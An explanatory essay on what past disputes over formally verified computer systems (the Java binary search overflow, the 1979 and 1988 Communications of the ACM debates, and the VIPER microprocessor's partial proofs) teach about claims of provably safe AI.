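# What past controversies over verified computer systems teach about claims of provably safe AI

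## What does it mean to prove a computer system correct?

Formal verification means proving that a description of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system has to do. The proof consists of explicit logical steps, usually checked by a computer. *QED at Large* (Ringer et al., 2020), a survey of the field, dates the first such proofs to 1949, when they were done on paper for simple programs, and the first software to support the work to the 1970s. Since the 1980s, engineers have applied the method to microprocessors, compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, and they or their employers have described some of the results as mathematically proved correct. Other experts and customers disputed several of those descriptions, once in a lawsuit. These disputes are relevant again because some AI researchers now propose similar guarantees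 for AI systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "correct". A customer who hears that a chip is correct will probably assume it does what it should. A verifier means only that one mathematical description agrees with another.

### From an intention to a working machine

The intention is what someone wants a machine to do, and the specification states it mathematically. A model is a mathematical description of the system, such as its circuits or what each line of its program does. The deployed artifact is the physical chip or compiled program that people use. A proof can show that the model satisfies the specification, because both are mathematical, but it cannot show that the specification captures the intention or that the model matches the artifact.

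*The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, a paper by Cohn that grew out of work on the British VIPER microprocessor, gives the clearest early statement of this limit. Cohn argues that logic cannot operate on the designers' intentions, which exist in their minds, or on the device itself, which people can only observe and measure. Engineers can write a formal description of each, but no proof can establish that the description is accurate.

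The step from intention to specification can go badly wrong without any programming error. Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* discusses a case from 1960, when the American ballistic missile early warning system mistook a rising moon for a massive missile attack. Suppose a specification had required an alarm whenever a large object came over the horizon. A program could satisfy it perfectly and still raise the alarm at moonrise. Smith (1985) used the same incident in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, to argue that a program proven correct may still not do what people intend.

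Real projects put several steps between specification and model. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (May 2026) describes Apple's proofs for two algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The code is part of a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple's engineers translated the published US standards by hand into the formal language of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. They also translated their own C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. A separate tool verified that the Cryptol version matched the C code, and a translator converted it to Isabelle, where the engineers needed more than 50,000 proof steps to show that it agreed with the translated standards. Some routines were hand-written in assembly, the processor's own instruction language, and the engineers proved each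 one equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

A tool can check only one of the two hand translations in this chain. If an engineer had made a mistake in translating the C code, the tool that compares it with the Cryptol version should have exposed it. The standard is written for human readers, so people can check its translation only by careful reading and testing. The method in Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* makes both easier, because the formal specification follows the standard's text almost line by line and engineers can run it against official test data. This lowers the risk of a mistranslation considerably, but people must still judge whether the specification matches the standard.

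At the other end of the chain Apple assumes that its compiler, the program that turns C code into processor instructions, behaves correctly.

### Who checks the proof, and what people still take on trust

Nobody can check 50,000 proof steps by eye, so verifiers use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. People or AI systems write the proofs, and the software checks them. Examples include Isabelle, HOL, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). These are large programs with many convenience features, so they have bugs. The usual remedy is to let only a small core of the program, the kernel, accept a proof.

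*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces one version of this design to Robin Milner's work on the Edinburgh LCF system in the 1970s. Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data that only the logic's inference rules can produce. One rule, for instance, takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". A buggy search procedure outside the kernel may fail to find a proof, but it can produce a theorem only through these rules. In Rocq and Lean, the search instead produces a complete proof as data, and the kernel then checks it. HOL Light's kernel has only several hundred lines of code, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019).

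This division of labour also lets engineers accept proofs from AI systems. At Microsoft, AI agents write and repair Lean proofs about cryptographic code, while people focus on reviewing the specifications. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) reports a similar arrangement with two commercial AI provers. It does not matter how an agent found a proof, as long as the kernel has no soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement.

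The kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. Ringer and colleagues credit the concept to John Rushby, who introduced it in 1981 for computer security. They say it usually includes the proof-checking tools, the formal models of components such as the processor, and components that have no formal model, often including the operating system.

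A good published example of such a list belongs to seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The seL4 proofs cover its C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what they leave to trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the system up
- hardware that works as the formal model predicts
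- devices with direct access to memory that do not overwrite the kernel

The page also names the proof assistant and the consistency of logic itself as assumptions, and it advises readers to worry about these least.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code that has machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Engineers can move this boundary. On some processors, the seL4 team has a further proof that covers the compiled binary, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Apple still has to trust its compiler. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain outside the boundary. According to the seL4 page, the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

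### Proof and testing

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Meyer observes in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that a failing test proves the program wrong. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result on that input. As Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Meyer gives the example of a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 585 years.

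Testing can prove a function correct when it has few enough possible inputs to try them all. A function that takes a single byte, for example, has only 256. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew this. Such functions are rare in the systems that people want to verify.

A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow because it reasons about an arbitrary input. While verifying an early version of one algorithm, for example, Apple found a missing step that its existing tests would not have caught. In rare cases, the omission would have pushed values out of their expected range and produced wrong output.

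However, testing has the advantage of running the compiled program on a real processor, with whatever faults the compiler and processor have. A proof covers every input, but only in a model of the system. Apple used both testing and proof, partly for this reason and partly because one of its tools could not handle every possible message length for one of the algorithms.

### Binary search

A short program shows how a valid proof and a faulty program can go together. Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted list. It keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, which at the start mark the two ends of the list. In each round it computes the position halfway between them:

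`mid = (low + high) / 2`

rounding down if necessary. If the element at `mid` is smaller than the key, the program moves `low` to `mid + 1`. If the element is larger, it moves `high` to `mid - 1`. If the two are equal, the program has found the key and returns `mid`. If `low` ever passes `high`, it reports that the key is absent.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every round. The invariant is that if the key is in the list, it lies between `low` and `high`. This holds at the start because `low` and `high` enclose the whole list. In each round, if the element at `mid` is too small, so is everything before it, since the list is in order, and the program can discard those positions without losing the key. If the element is too large, the program can likewise discard it and everything after it. Each round discards at least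 the position `mid`, so the loop must end. When it does, either the program has found the key or no positions remain, in which case the invariant implies that the key is not in the list.

All of this requires `mid` to lie between `low` and `high`. For ideal integers, which can be arbitrarily large, this is true whenever `low` ≤ `high`, because 2 × `low` ≤ `low + high` ≤ 2 × `high`, and halving gives the result.

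Java's standard integers occupy 32 bits and run from -2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds the upper limit, it wraps round to the negative end, as if 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, had been subtracted. Suppose a program is finding the midpoint between two list positions, with `low` at 1,500,000,000 and `high` at 2,000,000,000. Their sum is 3,500,000,000, which the machine stores as -794,967,296. Half of that is -397,483,648, but the midpoint should be 1,750,000,000. Lists have no negative positions, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program may do anything.

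This happened in practice. A user of a test version of Java reported it in May 2004, and OpenJDK (2004) preserves the report. The user had searched for the value 1 in a list of 1.1 billion bytes, all of them zero except the last. Java stopped with an error that named position -1,064,671,149. Working through the rounds by hand gives exactly that number:

| Round | `low` | `high` | Stored sum | `mid` |
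|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 1,099,999,999 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 1,099,999,999 | -2,129,342,297 | -1,064,671,149 |

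Joshua Bloch, who had written the Java code, explained in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the same fault was in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct, and then tested, in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. The fault had gone unnoticed there for two decades, and in Java for about nine years.

Bentley's argument is valid for ideal integers, but its model of arithmetic was wrong for the machines that ran the program. Bentley had seen this gap. Meyer quotes the original 1983 magazine column, in which Bentley called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would show that the program was free of errors such as "word overflow". Bloch's post does not mention this caveat.

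There are two ways to make the proof apply to the program again. One is to change the program to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives the same number but never leaves the permitted range. The other is to keep the program and assume that the list has at most 2^30 elements, about 1.07 billion. The sum then always fits into 32 bits, and the old proof holds for machine integers too. In the 1980s everyone met that assumption without thinking about it, because a longer list was, in Bloch's word, "inconceivable". Memory then grew enough to hold longer lists, and the program became faulty although nobody had changed it. Bloch's first suggested fix for C was also faulty, because it relied on the result of an overflowing sum, which the C standard leaves undefined. Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

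Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and that programmers must test as well. The advice is sound, but this case supports it only weakly, because Bentley did test the program, and only a test with more than a billion elements would have revealed the fault. A proof about 32-bit arithmetic would have revealed it sooner. The verifier would have had to show that `low + high` never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and would have failed. Later projects do take on such proofs. The seL4 project, for example, lists the absence of arithmetic exceptions among the consequences of its proofs.

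Cohn wanted every claim of verification to state its level of detail and its working assumptions. In *what's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, Andronick makes a similar demand of anyone who promotes seL4. Their advice amounts to asking three questions about any claimed proof: which property was proved, of which model, and under which assumptions? For the textbook binary search, the property is that the program returns a position that holds the key or correctly reports that there is none. The model is a program that uses integers of unlimited size. The assumptions are that the list is sorted and that nothing changes it during the search.

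## Can a mathematical proof apply to a working machine?

Knowing which property was proved, of which model and under which assumptions, is useful only if a proof can give people confidence in a machine. Two papers in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, argued on principle that it cannot. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nobody would have good reason to believe a long proof about a program. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that even a flawless proof could not guarantee what a physical machine will do.

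### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues begin with mathematics, where hardly anyone checks a theorem step by step in formal logic. Instead, a mathematician explains the idea to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who like the result restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, so there are many chances to find a mistake. Mathematicians have found more than fifty proofs of one of Gauss's laws about prime numbers, for example.

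Publishing a proof does little to establish that it is correct. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map went unrefuted for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results by long calculations. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group agreed with the Americans.

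De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get none of this attention. Such proofs are long and shallow, and "nobody is ever going to read" one. A 300-line routine might need a 20,000-line proof. Programs also change constantly, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof of one version should help with the next. They concluded that people could only accept such a proof on faith or ignore it.

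De Millo and colleagues also considered letting a computer do the checking. If it printed "VERIFIED", the programmer would know that the program matched its specification, but not how it would behave outside the limits that the specification assumed. Worse, people who believe that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so a failure does more damage. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors in running programs because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. In any case, De Millo and colleagues thought the computer would always print "NOT VERIFIED" for a real program, because real programs are too complex to be perfect.

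### The replies of 1979

The magazine printed several letters that November. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) were delighted with the paper. Pomerantz, who managed business computing, was glad to learn why he did not need to look for proofs of his company's programs.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed with De Millo and colleagues. In a letter, he compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. He argued that, since Robert Floyd and others had shown how to reason about programs mathematically, a program without a demonstration of its correctness was merely a conjecture. He did not want "a general election" to decide whether a theorem is correct. He also pointed out that the journal issue containing De Millo and colleagues' paper included the Association for Computing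 Machinery's rules for publishing programs, which covered indentation and dialects of Fortran but did not ask for any demonstration of correctness. Lamport asked only that programmers have to convince their readers in the way that mathematicians convince each other, a standard that De Millo and colleagues had themselves recommended.

In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said the paper made excellent observations. But he objected that it presented a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive people advocated, though he admitted there had been quite a few such people.

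The longest letter came from W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University. To show that program proofs can interest people, he described an eleven-line program that a colleague could not prove would ever stop. The program sorts 100 numbers by comparing the number at its current position with the next one. If the two are in the wrong order, it swaps them and moves back one place; otherwise it moves forward. Because it moves in both directions, it is not obvious that the program will ever reach the end of the list.

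Maurer had driven about a mile from the colleague's office when the answer came, and he turned back to deliver it. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and consider the quantity 2U − I + 99:

- If the program steps forward without a swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, and the quantity falls by 2 − 1 = 1.
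- If it swaps at the start of the list, where it cannot step back, it steps forward instead. U falls by 1, I rises by 1, and the quantity falls by 3.

The quantity is a whole number that falls in every round. It cannot drop below zero, because U is never negative and I is at most 99 while the program is running. The program must therefore stop.

De Millo and colleagues replied that this example supported their own argument. Maurer could think about the program while driving, they said, because it was short, clean and interesting. They doubted that anyone would do the same for a report-printing routine deep inside an accounting package, because the code of that kind they had seen was valuable but very boring.

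Maurer had a better reply, which does not depend on anyone's interest. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also answered the objection about changing programs. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and if one subroutine changes but still meets its specification, the other proofs remain valid.

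Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, sided with the critics and asked who would verify the verifier, and who would verify that second verifier. De Millo and colleagues thought his point was technically correct but did not think it made verification meaningless. They wanted objective evidence that proving programs worked as well as ordinary testing, and in 1979 they saw none.

### What machine checking answers

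Machine checking answers the complaint that nobody will read the proofs, because a proof assistant's kernel checks all 50,000 steps of Apple's proof with the same rigor. seL4 and Apple's library have both been verified, so the prediction that no real system ever would be was also wrong.

Checking proofs by machine shifts trust to the checker, and checkers have had faults too. The shift is still worthwhile, because every proof written for a checker relies on the same small kernel, which gives many people a reason to read it, use it and look for faults. De Millo and colleagues admired much the same social process in mathematics, but here people apply it to one small program instead of thousands of dull proofs.

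People also need to review the specification, and the 1979 argument is still strong on this point. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A checker cannot detect whether the specification has left one out. Maurer conceded that a verified program might still send somebody a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. Lipton (2022), in *discussion about proving again*, still maintains that the correctness of real systems is too complex, and too full of special cases, for the proof methods of mathematics. That would be a fair objection to verifying a payroll, but it is much weaker for an algorithm with a precise published standard.

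The Titanic effect is a warning about how people behave once they have a proof, and careful teams take it seriously. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes asking Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project what the team still tests. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, timing, and whether the verified functions do what the designers intended.

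The critics stressed that programs are not continuous, so changing a single bit can ruin one. This also counts against testing, and Paulson draws the opposite lesson from it. An experienced driver can guess from a short test drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A program is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Fetzer's argument

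Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view they had confused proofs with sketches of proofs, and the approval of other mathematicians only helps to decide which sketches correspond to real proofs. His own argument would hold even if every proof were perfect. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by deductive proof, how a program will perform when a machine runs it.
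2. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
3. A program running on a machine is a physical system of causes and effects. People can learn how it behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no deductive proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

A completely reliable guarantee of this kind, Fetzer wrote, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

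The University at Buffalo's reading list on the dispute, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), lists fourteen letters to the magazine from 1989 alone. In the angriest, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it. They said he was attacking a parody, since he cited nobody who promised certainty about physical hardware, and accused him of ignoring a large body of work on compilers, operating systems and hardware.

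In his reply, Fetzer compared the ten to religious zealots, but conceded that a sentence he had written about assembly language might be literally false. The editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, answered that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision. Both Fetzer and the ten cited Cohn's work on the VIPER chip as a proper treatment of the limits of proof.

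Whether the first premise was a parody depends largely on what C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification and Fetzer's main target, believed. In 1969 Hoare called programming "an exact science", in which people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But he specified "in any given environment", and said elsewhere in the paper that confidence would still depend on the reliability of the electronics. In 1986 he described computers as mathematical machines and programs as mathematical expressions, but then wrote that all the actual evidence was against these principles. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, complained in 1990 that Fetzer had quoted the description without the retraction.

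Fetzer's argument did have some basis, however. In his remark about electronics, Hoare also looked forward to establishing the correctness of the hardware "with mathematical certainty". As Cohn argued, that is possible only for a model of the hardware.

### A theorem plus evidence

Fetzer's best critics accepted most of what he said about machines but denied that it mattered much. The verification researchers Bevier, Smith and Young wrote that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but that the difference is small. They sought accurate prediction rather than certainty, and argued that rejecting mathematical models because of this difference would mean rejecting physics as well.

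The logician Jon Barwise developed this reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in September 1989. In applied mathematics, people prove a theorem about a model and then rely on separate evidence that the model fits the world. For a computer, the theorem is that the model satisfies the specification. The evidence, from tests and knowledge of how the machine was built, is that the machine behaves like the model in the respects that matter. Together they support the conclusion that the machine satisfies the specification, but that conclusion is no more certain than the evidence. Dudley compared this to astronomy, where people can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be.

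Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people design the machines and understand them well. He was much less confident about models of a computer's surroundings and its users. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many faults arise from situations that a program's designers did not foresee, and Barwise worried about this most in systems such as air-traffic control.

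Fetzer answered that he had never called verification useless, and had argued only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. In a later online post, he said he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and cited pages of the 1988 article to show it. By then the two sides agreed on most of what a proof can do, and were mainly arguing about whether verifiers had claimed more than that.

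Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, still regards the claim of impossibility as simply false. Every program satisfies a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that no program on a real machine can ever be proved to meet a specification, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the machine. Fetzer's third premise applies again once a specification requires something that faulty hardware could prevent.

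Paulson says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely. But it also applies to people who test a machine thoroughly and then describe its behaviour as mathematically guaranteed. The argument is not a reason to stop proving things about programs, just as it is not a reason for engineers to stop calculating the loads on a bridge.

### Different standards of proof

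The two sides also meant different things by "proof". De Millo and colleagues meant an argument that convinces other mathematicians, while Fetzer meant a sequence of formulas, each either given at the start or derived from earlier ones by fixed rules. Barwise objected that such a sequence is only a model of proof. Mathematicians had proved theorems for thousands of years before anyone invented formal systems. They also often prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry, and Barwise knew of no general formal rule for that step.

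The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied these differences. *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing* (Hamilton, 2002) records, in notes on MacKenzie's work, that Karl Mannheim, who founded the sociology of knowledge, had excluded mathematics and logic from it. MacKenzie studied them in the same way as other kinds of knowledge, by looking at how particular groups come to accept a proof. He did not treat all methods as equally good, and he used Lamport's comparison with geometry to explain what deduction can do that testing cannot.

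MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, asks what happens to proof when people use it in commerce and law rather than in lecture theatres. Courts are used to proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas logical proofs seem to leave no doubt at all. This difference came to matter in practice when a company that had licensed the VIPER chip sued over the claim that the chip was mathematically proved.

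## Was the VIPER microprocessor proved correct?

VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) was a 32-bit microprocessor that John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. They intended it for aircraft controls, nuclear reactors and other systems in which a computer fault could kill people. Its main attraction was supposed to be a mathematical proof that the design met its specification. Researchers finished one part of the proof and got a long way with another, but nobody ever completed it. The dispute, which reached the courts, was about whether the work done by then justified calling VIPER proved. Nobody had found a design fault in the chips at that point.

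### Four descriptions of one chip

Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, complained that ordinary microprocessors were too complex to analyse, and that they merely set a flag and carried on when a sum overflowed. VIPER had no interrupts or floating-point arithmetic, and needed fewer logic gates than the Z80, a popular 8-bit processor of the 1970s. VIPER stopped and signalled an error if a signed sum overflowed, if a program computed an address outside the memory, or if the memory did not reply within 63 clock cycles. A backup could then take over. On VIPER, the overflowing sum in the binary search would have stopped the processor before the program could use the result as a list position.

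The simple design also made a proof look feasible, and there was official interest in one. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become compulsory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths, as MacKenzie recounts in *The Fangs of the VIPER*, a chapter of *Knowing Machines*. Even for VIPER, getting from the specification to the gates in one step was out of the question. The designers therefore planned four descriptions, each more detailed than the last:

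- The top-level specification is a function called `NEXT`. It takes the contents of the memory and registers and gives their contents after one instruction.
- The major-state machine divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory or doing arithmetic.
- The block model describes the main components, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
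- The gate-level design consists of the individual logic gates. The manufacturers produced it from the block model and made the chips from it.

If each description satisfies the one above it, the gates satisfy the top-level specification. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed these links for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, with the findings below.

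| Link | Attempt | State |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cullyer's proof by hand | Invalid, because the major-state machine contained errors |
| Top level to major-state machine | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Complete |
| Major-state machine to block model | None | No proof |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Block model to gates | RSRE's simulations | No proof that they covered every case |

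### The proof that Cohn finished

Cullyer spent three weeks on a pencil-and-paper proof that the major-state machine satisfied the top-level specification. RSRE then paid a group at the University of Cambridge to check the work by machine, and Avra Cohn redid the proof in HOL. This took her six person-months and more than a million inference steps. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reports the result.

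The extra work exposed errors that Cullyer had missed. For example, when the major-state machine fetched an instruction, it checked the legality of the previous contents of the instruction register instead of the new instruction. Brock and Hunt thought the failed hand proof was worth remembering, if only because it showed why machine checking is desirable.

Another mismatch led the designers to correct the specification. Pygott (1990), in *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*, explains that the mismatch concerned conditional jumps, which send the program to a new address only if a flag has the right value. Under the original specification, the processor stopped if the new address was illegal, even when the flag meant that it would not jump. The major-state machine checked the flag first and stopped only if it was going to jump, which was closer to what the designers wanted.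 The proof attempt had shown that the two descriptions disagreed, but people had to decide which one was wrong.

None of these errors turned up in the chips. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents from the ones Cohn was verifying, and they were already building chips when she started. Errors in her models were therefore unlikely to reach the chips, but Cohn saw that, for the same reason, a proof about the models gave limited assurance about the chips. The errors also supported her argument that nobody can verify an intention or a chip, because the models had been wrong about both.

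The finished proof also covered less than the main title of Cohn's report might suggest, though the subtitle is "the first level". Both descriptions represent the arithmetic unit by the same formal expression, so the proof did not need to establish what the unit does. It showed only that carrying out the phases of each instruction in order has the effect that the specification requires, whatever that expression means. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified on this basis alone.

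Moreover, Cohn soon abandoned the plan to connect the major-state machine to the block model, for technical reasons, and tried to connect the block model directly to the top level. The only complete machine-checked proof about VIPER is therefore not part of the argument from the specification to the gates.

### The proof that she did not finish

The second attempt, which Cohn (1988) describes in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, had three stages. The first was to write the block model in formal logic. RSRE had supplied formal functions for what happens inside each block, but only a drawing and some text for how the blocks fit together. Cohn had to combine these sources, partly by guessing from the line names in the drawing. In her first version she accidentally swapped two line names and deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty description. She noticed the mistake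 only later, while looking over the description unsystematically. HOL could not have detected it, because the deductions themselves were valid.

Cohn also completed the second stage, which was to deduce what the block model does for every type of instruction and to show that no type was missing. By then, according to MacKenzie, the partial proof had more than 7 million steps. She stopped at the third stage, which was to show that these results agree with the top-level specification.

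Addition is a good example of what remained to be done. A VIPER word has 32 bits. Read as an ordinary binary number, it lies between 0 and 2^32 − 1. To represent negative numbers, VIPER uses the usual convention that a word whose leftmost bit is 1 stands for its ordinary value minus 2^32. The top-level specification adds two words r and m as follows:

1. It puts a copy of each word's leftmost bit in front of the word, which gives two 33-bit words.
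2. It adds these as ordinary binary numbers and writes the sum as a 34-bit word.
3. It discards the two leftmost bits.

The block model adds the two 32-bit words directly, writes the sum as a 33-bit word and discards one bit.

These procedures give the same answer. Call the leftmost bits of the two words s and t. Putting a copy of s in front of r adds s × 2^32 to its value, and likewise for t and m, so the top-level sum is

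(r + s × 2^32) + (m + t × 2^32) = r + m + (s + t) × 2^32

The block model's sum is r + m, so the two sums differ by a multiple of 2^32. Keeping the last 32 bits of a number gives its remainder after division by 2^32, and adding a multiple of 2^32 does not change it. Both sums also fit into the words provided for them, so no bits are lost before the sums are cut to 32 bits.

The same thing happens with 4-bit words, where 2^4 = 16 replaces 2^32. Suppose the words are 1101, which is 13 as an ordinary number and −3 as a signed one, and 0110, which is 6. The top-level method extends them to 11101 and 00110, or 29 and 6. Their sum is 35, or 100011, and dropping the two leftmost bits leaves 0011, or 3. The block method adds 13 and 6 to get 19, or 10011, and dropping the leftmost bit also leaves 0011.

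Brock and Hunt thought it fairly obvious that the two levels agree here, but this was hard to prove in HOL. HOL treats a number, a 34-bit word and a list of 34 true-or-false values as different kinds of object, and the specification converts from one to another several times. A proof would first have needed theorems about these conversions, for instance that dropping the first two items of such a list and turning the rest back into a number gives the remainder after division by 2^32. HOL had no library of such theorems at the time, and nobody wrote one for VIPER. Cohn also had limited resources, thought the research results would not justify the effort, and expected some comparisons to need an intimate knowledge of the design.

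She was more cautious than Brock and Hunt about how obvious the remaining cases were. In a passage they quote, she called the additions, subtractions and comparisons "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". She gave her results to the designers, who read through them and found no obvious errors.

### What an overflow means

The top-level method uses the extra bit to detect when a result does not fit in a word and the processor must stop. A signed 4-bit word can represent numbers from −8 to 7, so if VIPER had 4-bit words and added 5 and 6, it would have to stop because 11 is too large. With the extra bit, 5 and 6 become 00101 and 00110, and their sum is 001011. The specification compares the leftmost bit that it keeps, here 1, with the bit to its left, here 0, and reports an overflow if they differ. In the earlier sum, 100011, both of these bits are 0, so the processor carries on.

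This rule is correct, but the formal work on VIPER never connected it to the idea of a sum that is too large. The designers could not state that idea directly because HOL had no negative numbers when they wrote the specification. Brock and Hunt pointed out that a programmer trying to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed numbers correctly could work out from the specification which bits come out, but not which integers those bits represent. Pygott later supplied the missing argument in an annex, covering the cases where both numbers are positive, both are negative or their signs differ. The argument is easy to follow, but Pygott calls it informal. Stopping on overflow, one of the chip's main safety features, therefore depended on the kind of reasoning that the project was meant to replace.

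### Checking the gates

RSRE checked the gates against the block model using a method of Pygott's called intelligent exhaustion. A simulator runs both designs side by side and compares their outputs. There are usually too many possible inputs to try them all, so the method leaves some input values unknown. If one input of an AND gate is 0, for example, the output is 0 whatever the other inputs are. An AND gate with 32 inputs has more than 4 billion possible input combinations, but 33 patterns cover them all. In 32 of these patterns, a different input is set to 0 and the others are left unknown, and in the last, every input is set to 1.

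When the patterns cover every possibility, this method is as good as trying each one. It also found errors in the manufacturers' first designs, which Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But the analysis of VIPER needed more than 6,000 patterns, and RSRE never proved that they covered everything. Brock and Hunt accepted that a simple program could check whether a set of patterns covers all the inputs, but showing that the simulations cover every output is harder and requires a careful reading of the design.

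Arithmetic is the worst case for this method, because the carry out of an adder can depend on every input bit. The number of patterns needed roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a 32-bit adder needs about 270 million times as many as a 4-bit one. RSRE therefore divided the arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices and checked only those. It relied on conventional engineering arguments to show that the slices and the carry circuits between them made a correct 32-bit unit. Cohn's work assumed a complete 32-bit unit, so neither her proof nor RSRE's simulations showed that the slices combined correctly.

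RSRE ran its simulations in ELLA, a hardware design language, but Cohn started from a version of the block model that RSRE had translated by hand into a logical language. No theory connected the two languages, so nobody could prove that the translation was accurate. In *VIPER project*, a paper for a NASA workshop, Kershaw (1990) said that most of the project's problems had arisen at interfaces like this one, and that future projects should make such interfaces rigorous or, better, get rid of them.

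RSRE did improve the gate-level check. In his foreword to the NASA review, Kershaw wrote that intelligent exhaustion had depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort". In August 1989 RSRE repeated the check on a new version of the chip, VIPER 1A, with a tool called NODEN. This confirmed the whole design except for some comparison circuits, which had too many inputs. The advance was substantial, but it came after companies had been advertising the chip for well over a year, and it did not complete Cohn's proof.

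### What the specification left out

Even a complete chain of proof would have covered only what `NEXT` describes, which is the normal execution of one instruction. `NEXT` does not cover resets, external error signals or a memory that fails to reply, so Cohn had to assume that none of these occurred. A fully verified VIPER could therefore still have reset incorrectly or failed to enforce its 63-cycle limit.

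The designers knew this. Describing a time-out would have required representing time and an input that might or might not arrive, and when they began they were not confident about extending their method that far.

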